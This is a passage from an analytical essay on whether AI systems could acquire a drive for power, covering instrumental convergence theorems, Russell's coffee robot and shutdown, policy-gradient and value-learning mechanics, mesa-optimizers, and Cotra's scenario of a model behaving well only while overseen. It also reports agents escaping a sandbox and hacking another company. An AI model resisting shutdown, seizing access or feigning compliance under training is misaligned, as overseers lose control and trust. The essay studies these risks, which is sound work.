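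A defender of the evolution-only reading could reply that such a search is itself a form of selection. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on what "selection" means. If it means natural selection, with genes and offspring, then the thirsty agents show that another process can turn a means into something an agent wants. If it means any process that keeps whatever scores well, then it may also cover AI training, which puts in doubt the claim that AI systems never went through selection. LeCun and Zador would need a meaning that covers every source of drives but excludes AI training, and they don't offer one.

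### Goals with an off-switch

Unlike the 2019 argument, Boudry's essay gives an account of how a machine's goals differ from an animal's. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills crew members to stop them from disconnecting it. Boudry thinks people find this believable because, until recently, the only goal-directed agents they knew were products of evolution.

Evolved creatures pursue many immediate goals, such as food, safety, friendship and status, and nearly all of these depend on staying alive. They also resist others who try to override their goals for selfish ends. Boudry argues that these goals persist from one context to the next, whereas a chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move. Chess engines don't resist being switched off, even when they are about to checkmate an opponent.

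Boudry thinks more advanced systems can be similar. He writes that their goals "should always be conditional and time-bounded". A developer would tell the system to do a task only while it is running, and always subject to further instructions. The developer might add a clause saying that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward to zero. Boudry offers this as an answer to instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on.

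The contrast between persistent evolved goals and conditional designed ones is less sharp than he makes it. Hunger fades after a meal, and stags fight over mates mainly in the rutting season. Selection can evidently build a drive that turns off, if turning it off was useful often enough to the animal's ancestors. The human taste for sugar did not evolve to turn off in supermarkets, because our ancestors never had them. So whether a drive persists in a new situation depends partly on which situations were covered by the process that built it, whether that process was evolution or training.

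In a follow-up, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and says that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature has non-negotiable drives tied to a sense of self, while a digital system has narrow targets and wants nothing beyond what people programmed into it. He uses deception as an example. A moth whose wings mislead predators has a stake in the result, because its genes spread if the trick works. A deployed language model has no such stake, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry concludes that the model only appears to deceive.

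An animal can have drives that do nothing to spread its genes. Mules are almost always sterile, yet they eat and avoid danger. They inherited these tendencies from horses and donkeys, whose ancestors were more likely to reproduce if they had them. An AI system's drives would likewise depend on what shaped it during training, so we can't rule out a drive for power just because the system gains nothing from power once it is in use.

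### What designers intend and what training produces

Boudry's rule is sensible advice about what goals AI systems *should* have, and a developer who could write a goal directly into a system would do well to follow it. But developers of a neural network choose only the data and the rewards, and the trained policy may not contain the conditions they had in mind.

His clause about shutdown shows how the two can differ. Suppose a system in training earns 1 point for finishing a task, and its overseers order it to shut down halfway through. If it complies, it doesn't finish and earns nothing. If it resists, it earns nothing under the clause when the overseers notice, but it finishes and earns 1 point when they don't. If the overseers miss one attempt in ten, resisting earns 0.1 points on average, so training would slightly favour resistance even though the clause is meant to prevent it.

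A developer can fix this by rewarding compliance, say with 0.5 points. Boudry offers the clause only as a passing suggestion, so the flaw does little damage to his case. The larger difficulty remains after the fix. Let p be the probability that the system resists when the order comes. Its average score is then

0.5(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.5 − 0.4p

The score falls as p rises, so gradient training pushes p down. Let q be the probability that the system resists in some situation that never occurs in training, such as an order that arrives after weeks of work. The score doesn't depend on q, so training puts no direct pressure on it. Because the same parameters influence both probabilities, lowering p will often lower q as well. Whether it does so reliably has to be tested, and can't be inferred from the word "conditional" in a developer's plan.

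Judging by his later essay, Boudry would probably answer that developers needn't write a system's goals or understand its mechanisms, so long as people decide which systems to keep, as they do with domesticated animals. Three researchers had objected that developers will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. He replies that this is probably true and carries some risk, but that dog breeders were in the same position for thousands of years, with no idea of the underlying genetics. He had already accepted that the workings of AI systems may be partly or largely opaque.

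This answer has some merit. Dogs show that people can shape motives they don't understand, and Boudry points out that AI systems, unlike wolves, have never been wild. But the answer supports a different conclusion from the one in the HAL essay. A dog's attachment to its owner is a lasting drive that happens to suit people, not a temporary target that lapses at the end of a task. If AI training resembles breeding, we should expect that it can produce lasting drives, and the hope is that they will be agreeable. Breeders could also select only on behaviour they saw, which is the same limit as with q.

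Boudry also supports his claim that today's systems want nothing much by saying that they will sit there until someone asks them something. A commenter replied that developers now build agents that pursue a goal for longer and longer periods. A system that waits for instructions could still have tendencies that show only once it starts work, so what it does during a long task is more informative than what it does when idle.

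### LeCun's later view

LeCun now puts much more weight on deliberate design. In an earlier Twitter post, reported in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that evolution gave humans drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that he had long recommended building systems that can only act to serve the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, these guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*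 quotes him as saying these would be the "AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans".

The 2019 essay already hinted at this by mentioning Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots may not harm humans, but its main reason for confidence was that AI systems did not evolve and so had no instincts. In the later version, AI systems are safe because people will give them the right instincts. This is an improvement in one respect, since it doesn't require evolution to be the only source of drives, but it makes safety depend on the designers' success. A drive to submit has to survive training and still work in conditions that nobody tested.

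The plan also concerns an architecture that LeCun wants people to build, which differs from today's language models. He has a separate reason for not fearing those. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris on 16 September that they are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park [박], 2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He added that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they don't give dangerous answers.

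Those remarks are about what AI systems can do, and they would be just as true of a weak system that badly wanted power. LeCun also expects this weakness to end. He says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will eventually match human intelligence in all domains. He expects that "we will still be their boss" even then, with AI systems acting like a staff of research assistants.

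LeCun's most direct comment on how existing systems behave concerns an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to confine them, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames leaky, badly designed sandboxes and calls the incidents totally preventable.

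Fareed Zakaria, a commentator quoted in Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, puts more of the blame on training. He says OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, and that these qualities made them keep searching for a way to solve the cybersecurity problem they had been given. His interpretation of the incident doesn't establish that the agents valued access for its own sake.

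The need for a good sandbox doesn't prove that the agents wanted power. LeCun could fairly say that a circular saw needs a guard too, though it has no drives. But if he is right that the agents were only carrying out their task, then they didn't need a drive for power to break into another company's systems, and the lack of an evolved one would not have prevented the attack.

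## Does a drive for power matter if an AI can reason its way to seeking power?

A system that can plan can seek power without having a drive for it, contrary to the evolution-only reading. A woman who wants only to open a bakery will look for a loan, a lease and a good reputation with suppliers because they help her open it, even if she doesn't enjoy having them.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents, including AI systems, have reason to seek the same means even when their goals are very different. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed several of these means, including self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and protecting one's goals from change. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* reports that he called them "basic AI drives". By a drive he meant a tendency, and an agent could have these tendencies purely because it reasons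 well about its goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines the instrumental convergence thesis with another, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. LeCun and Zador hold a similar view of intelligence. If both theses are true, we can predict some of what an intelligent machine will do without knowing what it ultimately wants. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would want to survive even with no instinct for self-preservation, because its goals would probably go unachieved if it didn't.

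### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook argument that LeCun and Zador's article set off in 2019. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off. If the coffee is worth 1 and the risk is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. Russell pointed out that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

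LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. He also thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective, and rather incompetent to have no way of adding more when the machine misbehaved. Zador doubted that disabling the human would be the best plan outside Russell's example, because people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves.

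In the example with numbers, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button makes the robot leave it alone, so LeCun is right that a small safeguard can be enough. But the robot needs a safeguard only because it already has a reason to press the button, even without a survival instinct, so Russell is also right that a machine can be dangerous without one. They still disagreed about whether people will reliably put in the correct safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the thread, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving that problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take that risk.

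Late in the thread, LeCun made a better objection, that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. This is close to how Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms. A system like that wouldn't reason its way to power, though training could still have given it a drive for power. The objection also covers fewer systems now that AI agents can work out how to escape a sandbox.

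In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner (writing as turntrout) complained that nobody in the thread saw what they should have been debating. He thought the question was how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it, given a particular environment and particular beliefs about the system's goals.

### What the theorems establish

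Turner and several colleagues proved the best-known theorems on the subject in 2021. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a detailed account of them. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from then on, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The fraction in front turns the total of future rewards into a weighted average.

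Their first theorem compares two states, one of which offers a copy of every option the other offers. Whatever one believes about the rewards, the state with more options has the greater power in at least as many of the possible shuffles of rewards among states as the other state does.

A simplified version shows how this bears on shutdown. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the agent is equally likely to rank the four outcomes in any order, there is a three-in-four chance that its favourite is one it can reach only by staying on.

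In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) assumes less about the environment. His agents maximise expected utility as they move through a finite tree of choices and chance events. He assumes almost nothing about what they want, only that they care about something, that any pattern of wants is possible, and that every outcome is equally likely to be their favourite.

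Tarsney counts a position as more powerful if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, though some agents will have no use for the extras. Staying alive usually expands an agent's options in this way, because an agent that survives can normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. If a position instead widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even make some small sacrifice for it.

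The results weaken if Tarsney relabels the outcomes before comparing positions, as Turner and colleagues do. An agent is then at least as likely to choose a position with extra lotteries as one without them, but not necessarily more likely. If the position widens the range in every direction after relabelling, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, but no longer certain to.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably prefer. His proof compares the power to rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, with the power to make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, the expected utilities are these:

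| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't tell which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to aim at the one good outcome.

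Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it depends on how well the agent expects to do without it. Suppose failure is worth 0 and near-absolute power is worth almost 1. An agent that otherwise expects 0.95 would accept a risk of failure of up to about 5%, while one that expects 0.4 would accept up to about 60%. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out some options, such as a quiet private life.

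### Would agents pursue what is useful?

Thorstad argues that people confuse the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. He separates both from the far stronger claim that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

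Thorstad also doubts that we can learn what an agent is likely to want by shuffling its values. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Someone with those two numbers swapped would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Similarly, we learn little about which values training will give an AI system by counting the ways to shuffle them.

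Thorstad shows how odd the counting can get by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. If the earlier example had thirty of these states against the three outcomes from staying on, the agent's favourite would be in Dreamland about 91% of the time. If the count were reliable, adding such states would be an easy way to make AI systems harmless. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, but that objection also gives us reason not to trust the count when it predicts resistance to shutdown.

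These are good objections to predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, but they are much weaker against an argument that starts from a known goal. We can see why Russell's robot presses the button, or why access to another company's computers might help an agent with a cybersecurity task, without averaging over random goals.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also objects that the models assume agents are intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand why they shouldn't. He later tried Russell's example of a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that it could recognise the problem, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do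 halfway through a long task if nobody raised the issue.

Thorstad mainly argues against the prediction that AI will permanently disempower humanity. But an AI system that takes access its developers never intended it to have is already seeking power, even if it would stop far short of disempowering humanity.

### Four ways to tell a drive from reasoning

If reasoning is enough to produce power-seeking, one might conclude that it makes no difference whether AI systems have a drive as well. But the two respond differently to attempts to prevent them. Suppose extra access would raise an agent's chance of finishing its task by p, finishing is worth V to the agent, and taking the access costs it c, through effort, risk or disobeying an instruction it cares about. Let d be the strength of any liking for access itself. The agent takes the access if

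pV + d > c

For an agent that only reasons, d is 0. The table compares it with an agent whose drive is worth 3, using invented numbers.

| Situation | pV | c | Reasoning only | Reasoning and a drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access helps | 2 | 1 | takes it | takes it |
| Access no longer helps | 0 | 1 | leaves it | takes it |
| Access helps, but an instruction forbids it | 2 | 4 | leaves it | takes it |
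| Access helps, with a heavier penalty | 2 | 6 | leaves it | leaves it |
| Same penalty, far more important task | 20 | 6 | takes it | takes it |

The clearest test of whether an AI has a drive for power is whether it stops seeking power when power no longer helps. LeCun's point about the coffee holds for a robot with no drive, because once it has delivered the coffee, power no longer helps it and it has no further reason to resist shutdown. Boudry's conditional goals rely on the same fact. But if a robot has orders to keep an office supplied with coffee, its task never ends, so power stays useful. An agent with no drive will also keep seeking power if it wrongly believes that power still helps, and will then look as though it has a drive.

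**Does it yield to an instruction or a cost?** Agents with and without a drive for power both give way if the cost is high enough, so this test separates them less cleanly. LeCun claimed in the 2019 thread that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, since otherwise orangutans and other non-social animals would try to dominate. The table shows that instrumental subgoals aren't always weaker. When its task is very important, the agent without a drive accepts a penalty that deters the agent with a drive on an ordinary task. Orangutans may have little to gain from dominating each other.

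Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power, which would make d negative. A strong enough aversion would outweigh any gain from seeking power. LeCun hopes to achieve roughly this with a hardwired drive to submit.

Gaining power usually takes time to become worthwhile, so a drive for power might show up in short tasks where reasoning alone would not lead an AI to seek it. Suppose an agent does one unit of work per step, and could spend ten steps gathering resources that would double its speed. Gathering them would reduce its total work on a fifteen-step task from 15 units to 10, but increase it on a hundred-step task from 100 to 180. An agent that only reasons should therefore gather the resources only when the task lasts more than twenty steps, while one that likes having resources might gather them on shorter tasks too. Turner and colleagues similarly conjecture that the best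 policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor γ is close to 1, so that distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Some kinds of power are useful immediately, though. For example, an AI can sometimes finish a five-minute task faster by stealing a password. So power-seeking in a short task is evidence of a drive only if the power couldn't have helped before the task ended.

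**Is it visible in the agent's reasoning?** Many language models write out intermediate steps before they act. A model that has worked out that it needs more access may write down why. A model with a drive for power may also plan at length, but its plan might not explain how the access would help with the task. This is the least reliable of the four tests, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and can write down a purpose that had no effect on what it did. Thorstad also points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to further its goals by announcing its plans.

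### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

The AI safety researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that the difference between instrumental and final (or "terminal") goals also affects how an agent treats everything around it. They imagine someone who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But when he goes to buy cocoa powder, he takes care not to melt the oven or smash the eggs, because he still needs them. Cocoa is only a means to the cake, so he can't sensibly pursue it in ways that ruin his other means.

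Wentworth and Lorell next imagine a restaurant chef who wants only the restaurant's long-term success. She doesn't know what future customers will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients and leaves the eggs where other chefs can find them. She also has a reason to keep clean plates and counter space available to her colleagues, because they help with nearly every dish. A chef whose final goal was a single cake might grab them all. Wentworth and Lorell propose building an AI whose goals are all instrumental, with no final goal above them. They hope it would stay out of the way of most other agents' plans and keep its own actions predictable and easy to inspect.

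If they are right, an agent that wants power only as a means to a goal won't seek it in ways that defeat that goal. An agent with a drive for power has no such built-in limit, so the difference between the two would matter for safety even while both are seeking power.

Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that any agents who know they share a final goal will want to coordinate. He predicted that an AI pursuing only means would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and he saw no reason for it to respect agents with other final goals. Someone replied in the thread that the AI would build these things only where they didn't interfere with other plans, and would let others use them.

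Another commenter thought the argument fails in policing and war, where the aim is often to stop someone else's plan. A third described a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night. The others thought it harmless because no people were nearby, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons. An agent has to care about others before it will avoid interfering with their plans.

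Russell's robot shows how much these objections matter. It would look after the cups and the coffee machine because it needs them to make coffee, but it would still incapacitate the person, whom it doesn't need.

### Is the human drive evidence that power is widely useful?

Human evolution gives limited support to instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for many different ends. If selection turned power-seeking into a drive, then power must have helped our ancestors fairly reliably, over many generations and in varied surroundings, which is some evidence that it is widely useful. But in all of those surroundings it helped with one end, reproduction, and our ancestors were competing with rivals for mates and food.

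Tarsney points out that one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering pizza who will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests, which gives each friend absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, more power for one means at least somewhat less for others. Our ancestors must often have been in that situation, but an AI system proving a theorem may have no rivals.

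A rough calculation shows how little we can conclude from the human drive for power. Suppose we start out equally confident that power helps with most goals, that it helps mainly in contests with rivals, and that it seldom helps. Suppose too that humans would have evolved the drive with probability 0.6 in each of the first two cases and 0.1 in the third. Learning that humans have the drive then lowers the probability that power seldom helps from 0.33 to 0.08 and raises the other two probabilities to 0.46 each. The drive therefore gives us no reason to favor either of those two possibilities over the other, and a solitary AI system would have reason to seek power only if power helps with most goals.

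Comparing different drives suggests that staying alive is useful far more widely than dominating others. Male and female elephants both need food, water and safety, yet on LeCun and Zador's account only the males frequently seek dominance. If dominating others helped an elephant get most of what it needs, we would expect both sexes to do it. Animals of both sexes do generally avoid danger, although selection favored even survival only because dead animals leave no more offspring.

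## How could gradient training turn a useful strategy into a goal?

According to the training reading, a neural network can come to pursue a strategy for its own sake because that strategy raises its score in training. A plausible mechanism could produce this effect, but the same mechanism also works against it, and which influence is stronger depends on the training tasks.

### What one update changes

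In policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, a system in situation s takes an action a and receives a reward R. The training program then changes the network's parameters, θ, by

Δθ = η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The last factor lists how steeply the logarithm of this probability changes with each parameter. The baseline, b, is roughly the reward the system usually gets in that situation, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes the action more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

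For example, suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds that a system collects extra tools before starting work. The parameter starts at 0, a 50% chance. The system happens to collect the tools, succeeds, and earns 1 point against a baseline of 0.5. With η set to 1, the parameter rises to 0.25, which raises the chance of collecting next time to 56%.

If the tools help, the update makes collecting them more likely, whether the system worked out that they would help or just collects tools whenever it sees them. This is because the formula has no term for the system's reason for collecting them.

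Reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The parameters that change most are the ones with the most influence on the action's probability, which needn't be the ones that produced the decision. People often say instead that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and Turner wrote something like this in the first version of his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* but later corrected it. If a system collects tools after careful calculation, the update can also strengthen a simple tendency to collect tools, as long as the network has parameters for both, so a strategy that began as reasoning could become a drive.

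### How value spreads to earlier steps

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which earlier steps helped. Many algorithms therefore also learn the value of each state, meaning the reward the system can expect from there on. A standard update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the state that comes next, r is any reward received on the way, γ is the discount for delay, and α is the learning rate. The estimate for a state moves towards the reward on that step plus the discounted value of the next state.

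Suppose an agent has to get a password, open a file and submit an answer, and it earns a reward of 1 only for submitting. All the estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1.

| After run | Has the password | Has the file open | Has the answer ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value moves back one step per run, until having the password is worth 0.81 although it earns no reward itself. In many methods, the quantity in square brackets also replaces R − b in the policy update. Getting the password, which is a means, then starts to work as a reward within training, because it immediately strengthens the actions that led to it, even on a run where the agent never submits an answer.

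This is closer to an animal's learned likings, which fade unless the pairing is repeated, than to an inherited taste for sugar. If submitting stopped earning a reward, the three estimates would fall back to 0 over the next three runs, and the policy would gradually adjust. Training keeps the password's value tied to the reward, but once training stops, nothing corrects the policy. A deployed system might then keep getting passwords that no longer help, unless it has learned to recognise when they don't.

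### When does training favour collecting everywhere?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system trains on many different tasks, and one shared parameter sets how likely it is to collect extra resources first, whatever the task. In a fraction p of the tasks, collecting raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. In the rest, it wastes time and lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Compared with never collecting, always collecting changes the average success rate by

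0.3p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.35p − 0.05

This is positive whenever p is more than 1/7. So training pushes the system towards collecting in every task, even if collecting is useless in 85% of them, because the benefit in the other 15% is so much larger than the loss.

A more flexible network could learn to collect only when it helps. It would then do 0.05(1 − p) better than a network that always collects, because it avoids the waste.

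| Share of tasks where collecting helps | Always collecting, compared with never | Extra gain from collecting only when useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.015 | 0.045 |
| 1/7 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.265 | 0.005 |

The last column measures the pressure against always collecting. That pressure depends on how much the system loses by collecting needlessly, and it nearly vanishes when collecting usually helps. In the bottom row, a system that collects selectively, but wrongly skips collecting in 2% of the tasks where it would help, does slightly worse than one that always collects.

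The pressure to collect less in tasks where collecting is useless also weakens as the habit grows. A system that collects 99% of the time rarely skips collecting, so its training includes few examples in which skipping it led to a better result. In a simple policy of this kind, the average push towards collecting less in those tasks is about 25 times weaker at 99% than at 50%.

We can also give the network both a drive and a capacity for reasoning, and see which one training strengthens. Let the log-odds of collecting be g + w in tasks where the network judges that collecting would help, and g in all other tasks. The general tendency g plays the same role as d, the liking for access in the earlier comparison between drives and reasoning, while w measures how strongly the network acts on its judgement. Suppose its judgement is always right, collecting helps in half the tasks, and both g and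 w start at 0.

At first, each success after collecting in a useful task raises both g and w, because increasing either makes collecting more likely. Under the average update, the chance of needless collecting climbs from 50% to nearly 80%. By then the system collects in about 97% of the useful tasks, so they offer little further gain, and the small penalty for waste begins to have a larger effect. The general tendency then shrinks, but returning to its starting point takes more than twice as long as reaching its peak did.

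In this model, a drive forms early as a by-product of learning something useful, and further training slowly removes it. How much remains depends on when training stops and how many tasks penalize needless collecting. A system that already acts on good judgement may never develop the drive. For example, if w starts at 4, so that the system already collects in 98% of useful tasks, g falls from the first step. This agrees with the evolutionary models, in which agents that can work out the value of a means gain little from liking it.

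Developers can strengthen the opposing pressure by penalising needless collecting more heavily. If the penalty were 0.3 instead of 0.05, training would favour collecting in every task only when it helped in more than half of them, and the gain from collecting only where it helps would be six times as large. But to add such a penalty, developers would have to recognise needless collecting.

### Proxy goals as saved work

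In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues made the general argument that training can produce a system with a goal of its own. They use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects networks by their output, so a network's internal objective can differ from the training score as long as pursuing it also produces a high score in training.

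"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose real objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It scores well in training because sweeping makes floors clean, but in use it scatters the dust back on the floor so that it can sweep again. Another robot's objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It also scores well in training, but later it discovers the soil in a potted plant and vacuums that up too.

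The sweeping robot is the closer parallel to a drive for power because it values the means to a clean floor. The second robot values a result of cleaning and treats the clean floor as a means to that result. Confusingly, Hubinger and colleagues call the second case "instrumental alignment" and the first "side-effect alignment".

A training score can fail to distinguish a means from an end even when the environment contains enough information to do so. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and only the light earns a reward. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a system that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit will both press as often as they can, so selecting systems by their behaviour can't favour either.

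That example makes the two goals equally good, but Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why training might favour the means, which they call pre-computation. Each time it acts, a system that cares only about the final objective has to work out which intermediate steps will help. If training builds in a desire for those steps, the system can spend its limited computation on planning how to achieve them. They compare this with human desires for food, resources and company. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would see no reason to avoid stubbing its toe until it realised that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

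This requires a fairly stable link between the means and the final objective, as the evolutionary models did. The link can be imperfect if pursuing the means directly saves enough computation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect more pressure towards proxy goals in complicated environments, where there is more to work out, and in systems that developers penalise for taking too long to compute an answer.

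They also expect proxies to come first. Gradient training improves each part of a network given how the other parts currently work. A system can benefit from wanting the means once it understands how its actions affect the means. To benefit from wanting the final objective, it must also understand how the means affects that objective. So a system may become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to care about what the developers were scoring. The two-number example follows the same course, but its later correction depends on having tasks where the means is useless.

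But they also point out a difference between people and machines that weakens the analogy. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but nothing they saw or felt revealed that DNA existed. To care about spreading their genes, they would have needed an inborn model of genes. A machine learning system may receive much better information about its objective. A coding model can read the instructions and run the tests, so it has less need for built-in drives that stand in for the objective.

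Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons but no experiments, and they expected such systems to appear mainly in the future. Their argument makes proxy goals plausible in general but doesn't establish whether power would be one of them.

### Why resources in particular?

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) extend the argument to acquiring resources. Their rule of thumb is that, all else being equal, a policy is more likely to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. A goal tied to one kind of task, such as finding red objects, will stop earning reward when the tasks change. But many real-world tasks require resources, so training on a wider range of tasks could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. They compare this with how humans evolved a desire for social approval.

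Varied training can help remove accidental goals, but it does much less to stop a means from becoming a goal when that means is useful nearly everywhere. Ngo and colleagues note that this broad usefulness also makes resources a convergent instrumental goal.

However, a consistent link between resources and reward doesn't distinguish a drive to acquire resources from reasoning that they would be useful. The two lead to different behaviour only in tasks where resources don't help, and there the drive lowers the score. So the argument needs another reason for training to favour the drive, such as the saved computation that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Ngo and colleagues don't draw the distinction in their main definition of a goal, which requires only that the policy consistently picks actions by predicting whether they lead to some favoured outcome. They add in an endnote that on a strict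 reading of "consistently", the policy would have to pursue the outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else, which is true only of final goals.

Another endnote covers goals that usually, but not always, go with reward. A policy might learn such a goal plus narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't. For example, it might learn to gather computing power except during short arithmetic problems, because those were the only training tasks where computing power was useless. It would then score as well as a system with no such drive. The difference would appear only in a new kind of task where computing power is also useless and the exception doesn't apply.

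A system may also learn several goals at once, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that honesty or obedience might constrain the others. But they worry that a system with a strong enough desire for, say, money will find loopholes in those constraints. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it will consider some money-making plans honest that we would call dishonest.

### Drives that survive because the system behaves well

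A drive that lowers the score should eventually disappear, as g does in the example. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra describes a way such a drive might survive. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks using human feedback, and takes only the obvious safety measures.

Early on, Alex understands little about its situation, and simple drives improve its score. Cotra's examples include being helpful, understanding parts of the world better, and finishing certain tasks faster. Later, Alex understands that it is in training and that people reward whatever looks good to them. Almost any goal then gives it reason to score well while people are in control, so many different goals would lead to the same behaviour. Training can't favour one of these goals over another, because they would all earn the same rewards, whichever early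 drive they developed from. Cotra compares the outcome with human desires for sex, companionship, money and prestige.

So a system could like collecting resources and still refrain whenever it expected collecting to lower its score. The 0.05 penalty would then change its behaviour in training but not what it likes. For this to happen, the system would have to understand its training well and plan for the long term, and it would have to develop these abilities before the drive faded.

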